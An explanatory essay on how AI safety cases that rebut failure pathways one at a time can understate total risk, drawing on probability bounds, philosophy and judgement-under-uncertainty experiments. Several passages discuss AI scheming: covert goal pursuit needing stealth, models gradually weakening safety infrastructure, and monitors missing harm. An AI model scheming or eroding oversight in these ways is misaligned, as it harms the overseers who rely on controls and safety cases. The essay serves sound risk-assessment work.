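# How AI safety arguments that rebut failure pathways one at a time can understate total risk

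## Why several small risks can make a large one

A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptably low. The approach developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. In nuclear power and rail, a regulator often has to approve a safety case before an operator may build or run anything. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, have begun to adopt the approach.

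Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system and its conditions of use. The objectives state what would count as safe enough, often through an acceptance threshold, a level of risk the system must stay below. In the paper's example, a system fails if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. The arguments and evidence must show that the system meets the objectives. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. Most practitioners think they work, but critics worry about false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review.

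A developer arguing that a system is safe usually divides the danger into failure pathways, which are specific routes by which the system could cause the harm in question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a safety case for one of Google DeepMind's models, traces pathways to outcomes including cyberattacks on national infrastructure, help with making a bioweapon and disruption of the financial system. The natural approach to such a list is to explain why each pathway is improbable, one at a time, and then conclude that the system is safe.

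A safety argument can show that each risk is below a limit even when the total risk exceeds it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants an AI agent to write their code. The top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm is below 1 in 10,000, and the argument splits the harm between two pathways: bad code that reaches the robots, and attacks by the agent on the company's other systems. If RobotCorp showed that the chance of harm through each pathway was just under 1 in 10,000, each finding would seem to meet the limit, but the total chance of harm could be almost 2 in 10,000.

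### The arithmetic

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two kinds of risk model. In a disjunctive model, any one of several events is enough to cause the disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely event. In a conjunctive model, several events must all occur, so the disaster is at most as probable as the least likely event. Real cases mix the two. A single pathway is usually conjunctive, since the model must attempt something harmful, the monitoring must miss it, and the damage must not be repaired in time. The list of pathways is disjunctive, since any one of them can cause the disaster.

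Total risk is the probability that at least one pathway leads to the harm, including pathways that nobody has listed. Leave the unlisted ones aside for now and write p₁, p₂, … pₙ for the probabilities of the n pathways on the list. The total cannot be smaller than the largest of these, since whenever that pathway leads to harm, at least one pathway has. Nor can the total exceed their sum. Adding the probabilities counts every harmful outcome at least once, and counts an outcome twice if two pathways lead to it together, so the sum may overshoot but cannot fall short. Mathematicians call this ceiling the union bound. Together:

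largest pᵢ ≤ total risk ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The total sits at the floor when the less likely pathways never occur without the likeliest one. It reaches the ceiling when no two pathways can occur together. If the pathways are independent, meaning that the occurrence of some makes the others neither more nor less likely, the total has an exact value:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each factor is the chance that one pathway does not lead to harm. The product of the factors is the chance that none does, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one does.

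Take a safety case with eight pathways at 2% each and an acceptance threshold of 5%. Every pathway passes comfortably. The bounds on the total, however, are 2% and 16%, and independence gives 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9%, nearly three times the threshold. Since the threshold lies between the bounds, the eight figures alone cannot settle whether the system is safe enough. That depends on how the pathways relate to one another. The same sum for longer and shorter lists:

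| Pathways at 2% each | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 5.9% | 6% |
| 8 | 2% | 14.9% | 16% |
| 20 | 2% | 33.2% | 40% |
| 50 | 2% | 63.6% | 100% |

Three independent pathways are enough to exceed the 5% threshold. For short lists of small probabilities, the total under independence is also very close to the maximum possible total, which is the sum of the probabilities. For two pathways with probabilities of 2 and 3 in a million, the difference is only six in a trillion. This is why reliability engineers often just add the probabilities.

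Specialists in safety cases know that small risks can add up. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a method that sorts the doubts remaining after an assessment by severity. One category is for doubts that are each below the threshold for concern but might exceed it together. In their example, an automated software-checking tool sends the items it cannot decide to human reviewers, who sometimes err. They write that "10 might be OK, but not 100" of these doubts.

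The arithmetic above requires 2% to be the chance that harm comes about by a given pathway. An analyst might instead mean the chance of harm once a particular hazard has arisen. If exactly one of eight hazards must arise, and each leads to harm 2% of the time, the total risk is 2%, not 16%, because the figures are averaged, not added. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use a weighted average of this sort, one of several methods for combining doubts, when the parts of an argument do not overlap. They also point out that an analyst can easily leave a gap when dividing a danger this way. Two hazards need at least three sub-arguments, one for each hazard alone and one for both at once.

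### Impossible pathways and unlikely ones

Going through a list item by item is sound when each rebuttal rules its pathway out. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor cannot run over a pedestrian in the street, so that pathway has probability zero, adds nothing to the sum and multiplies the product by exactly 1. If an analyst could rule out three of the eight pathways above in this way, the other five would give a total of 9.6% under independence. If the analyst could rule out every pathway, the listed risk would be zero regardless of the list's length. Extremely strong bounds work almost as well. Eight pathways at one in a billion each add up to eight in a billion, which is far below a 5% threshold.

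A safety argument can understate total risk when a rebuttal shows only that a pathway is unlikely and the writer then treats it as ruled out. Bloomfield and Rushby keep these two cases separate. If a developer refutes an objection outright, it plays no further part in assessing the case and remains only as a record for later readers. If the developer cannot remove an objection, or chooses not to, it remains as a residual doubt, and the developer must show that the risk it carries is small.

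People who argue that an AI system cannot cause a harm usually make an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. The DeepMind safety case makes this argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, by the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind's researchers argue that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that the model lacks at least one of them. A single true premise about stealth would rule out every pathway that depends on stealth, including ones that nobody had thought to list.

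The reviewers looked for pathways that do not depend on exceptional stealth and found precedents in ordinary accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to a privileged channel and a failure of the usual controls. Nobody was hiding anything, which suggests that a misaligned model might not need exceptional stealth either.

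A second weakness affects the total risk more directly. DeepMind's evidence for the inability comes from tests on proxy tasks, and Barrett and colleagues report that those tests only weakly confirmed the stronger claims about what the model could not do in deployment. Weak confirmation shows only that the model probably cannot do these things, which leaves a probability above zero to add to the total. Barrett and colleagues also expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they are right, developers will have to rely more on monitoring and other controls. Because controls mostly make harm unlikely rather than impossible, adding up the remaining risks will matter more.

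### Two opposite effects of correlation

Dependence between events pushes risk up in one place and down in another, and it is easy to get the direction wrong. For two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If two pathways, A and B, each have a 2% chance of occurring and are independent, both occur 0.04% of the time, and the chance of at least one is 3.96%. If they are positively correlated, so that B occurs half the time when A does, both occur 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one falls to 3%. With perfect correlation it falls to 2%. As long as each pathway's own probability stays fixed, positive correlation lowers the total risk because the pathways occur together more often.

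Let A and B be the failures of two layers of protection, say an automated monitor and a human reviewer, where harm gets through only if both fail. The probability of harm getting through is then P(A and B), the term that the formula subtracts. If each layer fails 2% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time, or 1 in 2,500. If the reviewer instead misses half of what the monitor misses, both fail 1% of the time, which is 25 times as often. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the second layer adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards, and they have formulas for estimating it. The RobotCorp case, for example, treats four protective properties as jointly sufficient, and Barrett and colleagues list as an open, high-severity objection that this holds only if the four have no failure mode in common.

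The rebuttals in a safety case often depend on a shared premise, so their errors ought to be correlated. That correlation lowers the total risk if each pathway's probability stays fixed, but doubt about the premise can raise those probabilities. Suppose the eight figures of 2% all assume that a premise about the model is true, and the premise has a 5% chance of being false. Suppose also that if it is false, each pathway has a 30% chance of leading to harm. Each pathway's real probability is then 3.4%. If the pathways are independent once the truth of the premise is settled, the total is 18.9%. This is lower than the 24.2% that eight fully independent pathways at 3.4% would give, because of the correlation. But it is higher than the analyst's original 14.9%, because each 2% figure left out the risk that the premise was false.

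The system itself causes some of this dependence. The reviewers of the DeepMind case describe "precursor" pathways, in which a model, or staff who rely on it too heavily, gradually weaken the company's safety infrastructure, and a later model exploits the gap. A precursor may cause no severe harm itself, but it raises the probability of every pathway that the damaged defences would have blocked. An analyst who assumes the defences are intact when estimating each pathway will underestimate all of those probabilities.

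### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers know the same problem as a puzzle about belief, which Henry Kyburg presented in 1961 using a fair lottery. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) reproduces a later version with a million tickets and one prize. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. If high probability is ever enough to justify accepting a statement, it is reasonable to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Many logicians also held that anyone who reasonably accepts two statements may accept both together. Applying that principle repeatedly leads to the conclusion that no ticket will win, although everybody knows that one will.

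Kyburg rejected the principle of joining beliefs together, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* calls agglomeration, and said that people who insisted on it everywhere suffered from "conjunctivitis". A person can be justified in believing each statement on a list without being justified in believing the whole list. The lottery also reaches the union bound's upper limit, because no two tickets can win together and the million tiny chances therefore add up to exactly 1.

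David Makinson made a similar point in 1965 without using numbers. As a graduate student, he noticed a mathematics textbook whose author admitted in the preface that errors must remain. The author believed each statement in the book but also believed that at least one was false, and both beliefs were reasonable. Although the author could not identify a specific error, the second belief was supported by general evidence, such as the author's own past mistakes and the record of other careful writers.

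A safety case that rebuts pathways one at a time has the same form as the book. It consists of claims that pathway 1 will not lead to harm, that pathway 2 will not, and so on, and its verdict is their conjunction. Kyburg accepted the separate beliefs without accepting their conjunction. A developer deciding whether to deploy a system cannot do this, because the decision depends on the conjunction. Refusing to believe anything that is less than certain does not help either. Kyburg objected that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world, and no safety case would pass by that standard.

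Makinson's later answer is to keep joining beliefs while tracking how much probability may be lost. He calls conjunction a "lossy" rule, like the compression of a digital photograph. The loss is limited because the improbability of a conjunction is at most the sum of the improbabilities of its parts, a result he traces to George Boole in 1854 and Ernest Adams in 1966. This is the union bound again, applied to beliefs. Makinson remarks that the lottery is far less convincing with a dozen tickets than with a million, but even a list of eight pathways can be too long if the doubts are large relative to the threshold. With doubts of 2% each, the third pathway brings the sum to 6%, past a 5% allowance. The rule is safe to use, Makinson writes, when the premises start well above the standard that the conclusion has to meet. To guarantee a total of at most 5% from eight equally likely pathways,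 whatever their correlations, each must be bounded at 0.625%, and a ninth pathway would lower that bound to about 0.56%.

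## Experiments on judging compound events and incomplete lists of faults

Many people who read a safety argument never add up the pathway probabilities, though doing so takes only a minute. They form an impression of the total risk from reading that each pathway is unlikely. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested the accuracy of such impressions with problems about bags of marbles, cars that will not start and hospital patients. People often underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will go wrong, and they give too little weight to causes missing from a list. Under other conditions, spelling out the possibilities makes people overestimate instead.

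### Bets on seven marbles

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between two gambles, one depending on a single event and the other on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

- **Simple:** draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red. The chance of winning is 50%.
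- **Chained:** draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48%.
- **At least one:** draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, again putting it back. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

A significant majority chose the chained bet over the simple one, and most chose the simple bet over the "at least one" bet, even though in each case the other bet was more likely to win.

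The two choices reflect the same mistake. A player loses the "at least one" bet by drawing seven marbles that are not red from a bag in which 90% are not red, which again has probability 0.9⁷. Anyone who thinks seven draws at 90% will probably all succeed should also think a 10% event probably won't happen in seven tries. The same holds for the safety case with eight independent pathways at 2% each. The chance that none of them leads to harm is 85.1%, and a reader who overestimates that figure must underestimate the 14.9% total risk.

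Tversky and Kahneman explain the choices by anchoring, the habit of starting from whatever number is at hand and adjusting it too little. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

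An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished arithmetic. One group of high-school students had five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and another group had five seconds to estimate the same product in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, so the group that began with the small numbers ended lower. For the marbles, people anchor on the 10% chance of success on one draw, adjust upward because they know that seven draws must improve the odds, and stop before they reach 50%.

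These bets are good evidence of the direction of the error but poor evidence of its size, because a person who values a 52% chance at slightly less than 50% will already prefer the simple bet. The choices don't imply that someone would judge the total risk from eight pathways of 2% each to be anywhere near 2%.

Two other possible explanations do not fit the results well. A dislike of complicated bets would explain why people turned down the "at least one" bet, but not why they preferred seven draws to one. If people had merely made random errors in estimating the 48% and 50% chances, their choices would have split almost evenly, with a slight lean toward the better bet.

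Averaging is harder to rule out. A person who judged a series by the average chance of its parts would rate the chained bet near 90% and the "at least one" bet near 10%, and would make the same choices that people made. Anchoring and averaging predict different results when the probabilities on a list are unequal. Suppose a reader has accepted a 4% pathway and then reads about a second one at 1%. Anchoring predicts that the reader's estimate of the total risk will rise too little, whereas averaging predicts that it will fall to 2.5%, even though the total can't be lower than the risk from the likeliest pathway. If readers average, a developer could make a system look safer by adding very unlikely pathways to the list.

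Tversky and Kahneman themselves applied their work on anchoring to engineering. People who anchor on the chance that a single step succeeds will be too optimistic about a plan that needs every step to succeed. They will also underestimate the chance of a nuclear reactor breaking down if they anchor on the chance that a single component fails, because the failure of any essential component causes a malfunction.

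Safety arguments contain both structures, and the errors push in opposite directions. If a pathway needs three independent steps, each with a 30% chance, its probability is 2.7%, and a reader anchored on 30% would guess too high. Eight independent pathways of this kind carry a total risk of 19.7%, which a reader anchored on 2.7% would underestimate. Someone who judged everything by intuition might make both errors and get close to the right total by luck. Developers, however, tend to calculate the probability of each pathway explicitly. If a safety case does this correctly but leaves the reader to combine the pathways by intuition, it removes the overestimate and leaves the underestimate in place.

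### The car that would not start

People judging the marble bets have all the information they need, but a real list of faults may be incomplete, and arithmetic cannot reveal what is missing. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied this problem in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results.

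Their tree showed possible reasons a car would not start. The full diagram had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus a seventh category for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each category, and their answers had to add up to 100. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

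The 93 students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Another 29 students saw a tree without those three branches. To match the first group, they should have assigned 46.8% to "all other problems", but they assigned 14.0%. A further 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. They assigned 22.7% to "all other problems" when they should have assigned 61.1%.

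The 29 students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that were still listed. The table compares their answers with the first group's figures for those remaining branches, scaled up proportionally to total 100%.

| Category | Full tree | Shortened tree | Full-tree figures, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
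| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |

The match is very close. On average, the students divided the failures as though cars had no starter and no ignition. The match is weaker for the other shortened tree, where rescaling would have given 16.7% for "all other problems" and the students gave 22.7%.

Each student's answers in this experiment added up to 100, so no student contradicted himself or herself. The inconsistency appears only when one group's answers are compared with another's. An assessor checking a shortened list for internal errors would find none. The "correct" figures of 46.8% and 61.1% come from other students' answers about the full tree, so they measure consistency and don't depend on how often real starters or batteries fail.

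The researchers then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. The 13 who saw the full tree assigned 6.0% to "all other problems". The 16 who saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches assigned 21.5%, but they would have had to assign 44.1% to be consistent with the first group. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people.

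That seems to understate how well the mechanics did. Simple rescaling would have put their figure for "other" at 9.7%, and they gave more than twice that. They moved 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Some of that difference may be chance, because there were so few mechanics. Expertise probably helped, but the mechanics still fell more than 20 percentage points short on a subject they dealt with every day.

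A second study reproduced the first result. It matters more for total risk because it also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged starting failures from all causes combined to be less likely than did people who saw the full tree.

A safety case that names several pathways and ends with a line for everything else is structured like the car diagram. The experiment suggests that readers will assign that last line a modest share of the risk however much the writer has left out, and that a shorter list will make the system look safer. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case added pathways that were missing from the original list, which is help the students given the shortened tree did not have.

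Psychologists disagree about why the "other" category stays so small. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that the diagram leaves out (availability). They may count a missing cause under one of the remaining branches because the labels are vague (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram and assume that it shows all the important causes (credibility). To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was and had people generate causes of the fault as a separate task.

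The remedy in a safety case depends on why people underestimate missing causes. If the causes do not come to mind, readers need prompting. If labels are vague, the labels need tighter definitions. Trust in the author is harder to address because it is often reasonable. A competent engineer includes the major causes in a fault tree, whereas the experimenters had deliberately removed them. A reader who gives little weight to unlisted pathways may therefore be right if the developer has searched hard for them, but badly wrong otherwise.

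### When the parts add up to more than 100%

The car experiment shows people giving too little to what is unnamed. It follows that they may be giving too much to what is named. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of both effects. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If H is the hypothesis in question and A is the alternative, the judged probability of H is

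P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging. The central assumption is that unpacking a description, or breaking it into named parts, generally increases its support. The names may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make possibilities they already had in mind more prominent.

Suppose a person would find one unit of support for each of four possible outcomes if it were named. Asked about the first outcome, the person weighs it against "anything else". That phrase is vague and brings to mind only two units of support, although the three outcomes it covers would have three if named. The person therefore judges the first outcome's probability to be 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, when an even split would be 25%. If other people judge the remaining outcomes in the same way, the four answers add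 up to 133%. Psychologists call judgements subadditive when the probability given to a whole is less than the sum of the probabilities given to its parts.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found this pattern among doctors. They described a 67-year-old man with an acute heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, and each physician judged one of four outcomes:

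| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives the admission but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these things would happen, so the figures should total 100%, but they total 164%. The physicians in every group also gave estimates above the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case there is outside evidence that the figures were too high.

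The researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes, each as specific as the other, which suggests that people don't simply inflate whatever they are asked about. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging different outcomes, and their answers still added up to far more than 100%, so the excess probably didn't arise because a question about an outcome hints that the outcome is likely.

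The method resembles a common way of estimating total risk, in which a developer asks its biology specialists about weapons, its security team about cyberattacks and its alignment team about scheming, then adds the answers. Like the physicians, each team considers its own pathway in detail and the rest only vaguely, so the sum may be too high even if the pathways do not overlap. If the eight figures of 2% were inflated by the same factor as the physicians' answers, 1.64, each should be about 1.2% and the total under independence about 9.3%, which is well below 14.9% but still above the 5% threshold. However, that factor comes from one medical case, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

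People may be especially prone to overestimating rare events. Slovic and colleagues report studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated annual deaths from 41 causes. Participants tended to overestimate the rare causes and underestimate the common ones. They estimated 564 deaths from tornadoes, compared with a statistical rate of 99 in a population of 205 million, and under 90,000 from all disease, compared with about 1.7 million. Someone who adds up risk estimates for a long list of rare pathways could therefore be adding up many small overestimates.

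Talking about a danger can have the same effect. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists who publicly raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Public discussion soon treated the hypothetical dangers as real, and the scientists came to regret mentioning them. Tversky and Kahneman similarly note that a vivid list of the difficulties an expedition cannot handle may make it look extremely dangerous, even if those difficulties are unlikely. They add that people may grossly underestimate the risk when the real dangers are hard to imagine.

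Redelmeier and colleagues also ran a medical version of the car experiment. They described a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 physicians at Stanford. Half estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Adding diagnoses to the list also cut the average for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

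These physicians did better than the mechanics. Their estimate for the unnamed causes was 72% of what consistency required, compared with 49% for the mechanics and 30% for students given the same car diagram. The missing diagnoses may have been unusually easy to recall, since pain in that part of the abdomen is a standard sign of appendicitis. The tasks differ too much to treat the three numbers as a scale of expertise.

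The wording of a list can change decisions as well as estimates. In another of the experiments, 148 medical students read about a patient with fever and headache who was taking steroids for lupus. When the text named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. Both versions said that many diagnoses were possible.

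Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking a hypothesis into specific cases raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. In a dispute about safety, a critic who describes ten routes to disaster will therefore make disaster seem likelier, and a developer who describes ten safeguards will make it seem less likely, even if neither tells the audience anything new. This gives some psychological support both to the complaint that lists of scenarios inflate estimates of AI catastrophe and to the complaint that lists of reassurances lower them. Tversky and Koehler also found less subadditivity when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking how many of 1,000 similar deployments would end in harm, instead of asking for the chance of harm in one, might therefore produce estimates for separate kinds of harm that sum more closely to the estimate for harm overall.

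### Examples that make an event seem less likely

Later experiments showed that naming examples does not always raise an estimate. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the named examples were typical of their category. Typical examples had no effect on the judged probability, and atypical ones lowered it. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although both phrases cover the same deaths.

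Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One item described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Tarantulas, unlike horses, are a typical example of a pet that such a child might hate.

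Across the items, the average judgement was 56.2 when the question named no example, 57.3 when it named a typical one and 44.6 when it named an atypical one. Two further groups studied the examples as part of a memory exercise and then answered the question that named none, and their averages were 55.1 and 55.0. An atypical example therefore lowered the estimate only when the question named it, not when people merely had it in mind.

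The result rests on seven items, after the researchers excluded one because students had rated its supposedly atypical example as more typical than its typical one. The drop for atypical examples held up in tests across participants and across items. The broader statistical interaction between typicality and how the example was presented was clear across participants but not across items, so it may partly reflect the choice of items.

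Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people read a broad category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. Someone thinking about what Sarah might hate already takes "some types of pets" to mean tarantulas and the like, so naming tarantulas adds nothing. Naming horses introduces an implausible case, which the reader may average with the plausible ones. As evidence of averaging, they cite work by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood on an outspoken, socially conscious woman called Linda. People found more support for the statement that Linda was a journalist than for the statement that she was a journalist or a realtor, even though the second must be at least as probable because it is true whenever the first is. A reader who averaged in the same way would judge the combined risk of a 4% pathway and a 1% pathway to be less than 4%.

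They also question how reliable the original effect is. In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky, who extended support theory, predicted in three cases that unpacking a description within a single question would raise its judged probability, and they observed the effect in two. In one of those two, people judged a trial more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than not to end in a guilty verdict. Many people probably forget about hung juries until someone mentions them. Hadjichristidis and colleagues propose that people may add up support when they think about frequencies or reasons, as with the trial, and average it when they judge by resemblance, as with Sarah and Linda.

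Separate judgements of the parts can also add up to too little. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions in which people's probabilities for a complete set of possibilities total less than 1. They trace this, like the opposite error, to the way people gather evidence for each possibility. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe the possibilities in those experiments as having low support. If that description is right, the finding may be more relevant to new technologies than the heart-attack study. Physicians can think of many patients who died within a year and many who lived for ten, but an assessor considering an AI system's first attempt at sabotage has few precedents for any particular route, and might rate every route as improbable because none has much evidence.

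Detail can lower an estimate for another reason. In *Unpacking Unpacking*, Redden and Frederick (2011) report six studies in which spelling out an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people already had the details readily in mind. They attribute this to people treating the effort of processing a more complicated description as a sign that the event is improbable. A full description of a failure pathway may therefore add nothing to what a specialist already knows, and make the pathway seem less likely only because the description is complicated.

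The variety of the examples in a description also affects how likely people judge an event to be. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, report four experiments with 1,115 participants in total. One question asked for the chance that an Italian businessman would travel within a month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Another version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. Overall, participants gave higher probabilities to descriptions with varied examples than to descriptions with similar ones. The proposed explanation is that people who read three eastern European cities keep thinking of eastern Europe, while scattered cities bring more of the continent to mind.

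Safety cases often contain phrases of the same form. "The model could bribe a cleaner or get past our controls in some other way" may sound less probable than "the model could get past our controls", because bribing a cleaner is an odd first example. When a list ends with "other routes", readers may think of fewer of them if the listed examples are three kinds of network intrusion than if they are one intrusion, one careless employee and one faulty update. These are guesses by analogy with the experiments on pets and cities. If they are right, an author's choice of examples alone could unintentionally change how large readers judge the unlisted risk to be.

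### From students to risk assessors

*Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach* (Keren and Teigen, 2004) describes the main aim of this research as studying people's intuitions about uncertainty and comparing them with the rules of probability. A professional risk assessor does not have to rely on intuition. Anyone can calculate that 0.9⁷ is 48%, and an assessor who writes down eight probabilities and applies the union bound will not make the marble mistake. But Tversky and Kahneman write that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases when they think intuitively, and that people with statistical training avoid elementary errors but make similar ones in more intricate and less transparent problems.

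Some psychologists doubt that these results show errors. Gigerenzer (1991) argues that most of the supposed illusions in this literature do not violate probability theory. The argument is weak against the marble bets, where the contents of the bags determine the right answers. It is stronger against the car diagram experiment, where each student's answers were consistent and a student could reasonably have trusted the person who drew the tree. Its strength against the physicians' 164% is in between, since no physician gave more than one of the four figures.

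The experiments therefore apply unevenly to expert work. The marble bets are most relevant to people who read a safety case without doing the sums, such as executives, journalists and perhaps some regulators. The car experiment is relevant to the assessors as well, because no formula will produce a missing branch. It also tested professionals in their own field, though only 29 mechanics took part. They were answering a questionnaire and, unlike a safety team, had no colleagues to consult, no accident records and no outside reviewer to look for omissions.

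Adding up correctly does not help much if the individual figures are wrong. In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people chose the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. After a 20-minute lecture on probability and calibration, a second group still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions, and 83% of those answers were correct. These were lay people answering what were essentially trivia questions, but seven internationally known geotechnical engineers did no better when they predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it.

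The form of a question can change whether people are too confident or too cautious. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that there was a 10% chance of the truth lying beyond each value. The truth lay beyond it 24% of the time. A second group saw typical answers from the first and gave the odds that each value exceeded the true one. Events they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. The first group was too confident, while the second was too cautious about the same quantities. A developer that asks its experts for a worst case with a 10% chance of being exceeded may therefore get a very different estimate of the risk from one that names a level of harm and asks how likely it is.

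Practice helps only if people can find out when they were wrong. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people could check their judgement by tallying how often events they gave the same probability occur, but that people do not naturally group events this way. Dam engineers had a record of failures. Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled, but that engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams. People assessing the risk of AI catastrophe have no such record, because no such catastrophe has happened.

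## The Reactor Safety Study and failures with a common cause

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s also had no record of the accident they feared most, a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats, melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without one. But engineers had data on how often pumps, valves and pipes fail. Probabilistic risk assessment uses such data to estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen, combining the estimates for each pathway into a total.

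The first full-scale example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years, and the study cost about $4 million.

### From components to a total

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. Each route through the branches is an accident sequence. Each fault tree, the kind of diagram in the car experiment, works back from the failure of one safety system to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees provide the probabilities for the branches of the event trees.

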